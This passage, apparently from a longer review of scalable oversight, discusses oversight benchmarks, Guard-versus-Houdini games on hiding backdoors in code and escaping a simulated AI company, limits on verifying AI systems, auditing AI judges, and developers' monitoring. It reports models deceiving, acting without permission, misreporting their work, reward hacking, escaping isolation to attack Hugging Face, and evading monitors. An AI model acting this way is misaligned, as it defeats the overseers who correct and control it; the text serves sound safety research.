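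Tests can also make useless oversight look good if the assistant happens to be honest. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the assistant picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge following OpenTrust would therefore be right just as often on those problems without providing any oversight.

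They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

The agent score difference (ASD) is $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the AI gains nothing by being honest. In a small trial with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single AI adviser gave honesty a smaller advantage than having the judge ignore the AI and score it on whether it agreed with the judge's own answer.

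To establish the base case, people therefore need evidence that they would have noticed if the first assistant had been dishonest, not just a good record. The trial had to simulate dishonesty by instructing models to argue for false answers, but a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better at it.

A developer's newest model may not be a suitable starting point. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, was not always honest about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. An older or smaller model with a better record might be safer, but the gap in ability at the first step would be larger.

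### How quickly confidence falls

Suppose people find a trustworthy first assistant, and each later step has a 95% chance of producing another one, given that all the previous steps worked. The chance that ten steps all work is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For a 95% chance of getting through all ten, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The steps may get harder as the models become more capable. If the risk of failure is 1% at the first step and doubles at each step after that, the chance of getting through seven steps is only about 18%. On the other hand, the steps might share a single point of failure. If the only risk is a hidden flaw in the method that would ruin all ten steps, and there is a 5% chance that it exists, the chance of getting through all ten is still 95%. When people notice a failure, they can discard the new assistant and try again, so the dangerous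 failures are the ones that leave people trusting an assistant they shouldn't.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate these chances by having language models play games. They call the sequence of steps *nested scalable oversight*, and count recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification among the methods that aim at it. In each game, a *Guard* tries to oversee a *Houdini*, usually a more capable model, which tries to get around it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

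$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings for the game. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. As a measure of general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answers better. They then fitted lines showing how each model's skill at either role rose with its general ability.

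Dividing a large gap into steps makes each game easier for the Guard, but the Guards must then win every game. The table applies the formula to invented cases where each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The advantage in the left column is the Guard's lead in game rating over a Houdini of equal general ability.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | Gap in general ability | Chance of success in one step | With more steps |
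|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9% | 6% with two |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% with two |
| 400 points | 2,000 points | 0.01% | 6% with ten |

In the middle row, a single step matches two players with equal ratings. With two steps, the Guard leads by 200 points in each game and wins each 76% of the time, so it wins both 58% of the time. When the gap is 2,000 points, more steps help a lot, but the plan still fails 94% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage to begin with, splitting the gap makes things worse.

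Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in four games at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers, who do not know which player is their enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to choose its side of a question | 51.7% |
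| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest chance of success, but a judge choosing between two answers at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a Guard acting at random in the other three games would almost never win. The chance of success tended to fall in all four games as the gap grew, levelling off at about 50% in debate.

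The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but not better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, but mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. More capable models did not hide the working faults any better. Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight so that the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini.

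These figures are not forecasts for real training, because the researchers told the models to deceive, assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and treated each step as independent of the others. They also treated winning a game as proof that the stronger model can serve as the next Guard, which is what the inductive argument has to establish. The experiment is more useful for showing that extra steps do not always help and that the result depends heavily on the task.

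Developers may also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models. If each repetition has a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one falls to about half after 13 or 14 repetitions.

### Verifiers that nobody has verified

However long the sequence is, someone has to verify the last assistant, and any AI system that does so needs verifying too. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this regress can never end in a guarantee.

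The argument builds on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what one program can determine about another. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an AI system is safe. For any program X, we could build an AI system that runs X and, if X finishes, publishes its users' private data. The system is safe exactly when X never finishes, so the checker would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every X, so no such checker can exist.

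Gumbau Mezquita applies this reasoning to systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain technical assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every such system whether its next change will preserve a given safety property. The same limit applies to a supervisor that also rewrites itself, and to that supervisor's own supervisor, so adding more levels of supervision still leaves the top system uncertified.

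The theorem rules out a procedure that gives an exact answer about every possible system before the system changes, but a developer needs an answer about only one. Similarly, no program can determine for every program whether it will finish, but anyone can see that a program which prints one word and stops will finish. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether a fixed, finite system is safe, though the search could take impossibly long. He also agrees that whether a particular deployed system ever fails is an empirical question.

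Developers can also avoid some of the theorem's assumptions. They can freeze a supervisor's parameters so that it does not change itself, as Google DeepMind did with its judge. The verifier in an interactive proof only has to check the claim it is given, and it can do so even when the prover is far more powerful. This counts against Gumbau Mezquita's argument that an adequate supervisor must be able to represent everything the supervised system might do, and must therefore be just as general.

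A related theorem in the same paper shows that an unsafe system can pass any fixed schedule of tests. The proof constructs a system that behaves well only on the inputs the verifier will examine. The construction requires knowing the schedule in advance. If people choose inputs at random and keep their choices secret, a system that misbehaves on 1% of possible inputs will probably fail within a few hundred tests. The tests could still miss a fault that only one rare input triggers.

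### Whether to train on such feedback at all

Some researchers would rather not depend on these steps. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues against building an "AI CEO", a common example of a system whose decisions people could not evaluate. It proposes that developers instead make AI systems reliable at simpler work that people feel competent to judge without help from AI systems trained to interpret it for them. It also expresses hope for broad agreement not to pursue more ambitious goals. On this view, scalable oversight research looks mostly like research on making AI more capable, presumably because it lets developers train models for work they could not otherwise reward.

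The post recommends one use for AI-assisted judgement, as a second safety check. A developer would deploy a system only if both unaided people and people with AI help concluded that it was safe. This makes sense for work that people can judge unaided. But unaided lawyers would have no basis for approving a contract of several thousand pages. If they refused to approve it, the rule would amount to the restraint that the post recommends. If they approved it by default, the decision would depend entirely on the AI-assisted check.

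In the longest reply to the post, a commenter argues that the danger comes from how capable a system is, whatever work people give it. If developers kept building more capable models but trained them only on feedback from measurable results, the commenter expects that those models would become good at predicting and manipulating the measurements, which invites catastrophic reward hacking. The commenter would much prefer a norm against creating systems capable enough to take over the world. If such systems exist anyway, people will probably want trustworthy AI systems doing complex work to help protect them.

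One participant defends restraint by arguing that the two norms are compatible. Both need people to be worried enough about AI and coordinated enough to act, so success with one would probably come with success with the other. The participant adds that the training method matters, because it may be a long time before developers who avoid reinforcement learning get systems that pursue goals. Another participant doubts this, because ordinary software could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result.

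Participants also disagree about what safety researchers should do if developers will pursue such feedback anyway. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight*, another forum post, observes that all the large safety organisations use scalable oversight in some form and concludes that researchers should try to make it safer. A reply to the first post argues that companies will have strong commercial reasons to find superhuman training methods once these become feasible. It concludes that safety researchers should leave the general problem to companies and study narrower ones, such as how to judge effects on people's wellbeing.

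Companies will probably fix the errors that customers notice, such as code that crashes, because they have a commercial incentive to do so. They have less commercial incentive to look for errors that nobody notices, which are the ones that make irreproducible feedback dangerous. Safety researchers therefore still have a reason to work on the problem, though more on detecting a judge's hidden mistakes than on improving its performance. The first post adds a caution about this whole line of reasoning, which is that one group's refusal can at some point change what everyone else considers acceptable.

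Developers have already gone beyond the limit that the post proposed. DeepSeek finished training its proof verifier without human labels, and OpenAI has published proofs that no expert had checked. But developers can still refuse a particular step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

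### Auditing verdicts that people could not have produced

Whatever developers decide, people can audit some of a judge's verdicts. Suppose auditors study 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. If the judge is wrong on a share $p$ of all its verdicts, and the auditors recognise every error they see, the chance of this result is

$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

For an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%.

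Auditors who recognise only a share $s$ of errors measure $ps$ rather than $p$, so the limit rises to about $1\%/s$. Auditors who caught only 27% of errors, like the unaided workers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 3.7%. The audit sets no limit on a kind of error that the auditors never recognise, so the judge could make that error on a third of its verdicts and still pass.

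A developer could estimate $s$ by planting 50 verdicts that it knows to be wrong, without telling the auditors which ones they are. If the auditors catch 40, $s$ is about 80% and the limit is about 1.25%. With only 50 planted errors, however, $s$ could easily be as low as two thirds, which would raise the limit to 1.5%.

Planted errors cannot represent mistakes that no one can recognize, since whoever plants an error has to know it is wrong. Developers can get a little closer to such mistakes by using errors that experts missed at first. For example, they could take one of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error and show an AI judge's approval of it to auditors who had not heard about the withdrawal.

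Each audit covers only the outputs that the auditors sampled from, so people need to take fresh samples as training continues. The samples should also include outputs that the judge rejected, because some of those may be correct.

### Stopping rules and developers' own practice

An audit is more useful if the developer decides beforehand what result would stop training. Otherwise there will be strong pressure to explain away a bad result during an expensive run. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for monitoring its models' behaviour, according to Help Net Security. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer could use the same default for rewards, stopping training whenever auditors find a serious error and resuming only when someone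 shows that the judge does not regularly reward that error.

OpenAI's monitoring already depends on AI systems vouching for others. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers. Simple probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene. People see mostly what these layers pass on, so they also need to audit a random sample of the cases the layers dismiss.

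OpenAI tested the system by replaying its agents' July attack on the company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This resembles a test with a planted error, but an easy one in that OpenAI had expanded the system after learning about the attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found ways around an earlier version.

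In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI cannot yet meet those industries' standard of rigour. If a run used AI feedback, its safety case would have to explain why anyone should trust the AI judge, including on outputs that people cannot evaluate.

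In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also said that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolating models and restricting what they can reach. Such containment limits the damage a badly trained model can do, but it does not show whether the reward was right.

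Developers also try to preserve evidence that does not depend on the judge's verdict. OpenAI's policy is to avoid letting graders score a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down. Graders may reward the model less accurately without seeing the reasoning, but people and monitoring systems can then read reasoning that the model has had less incentive to disguise.

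The policy is hard to follow consistently. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some of OpenAI's training runs, and that Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

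Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how far its models have automated its research. The models doing the rating may share blind spots with the models they rate. An audit should be feasible here, because researchers who worked on a project can say who chose the approach and who corrected the mistakes. Outside auditors could interview them about a random sample of projects and compare their accounts with the ratings.

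OpenAI has now given outsiders a larger role. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
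- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Together these provide almost all the evidence about a first assistant's goals that the inductive argument requires, but not the evidence about its ability to judge. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
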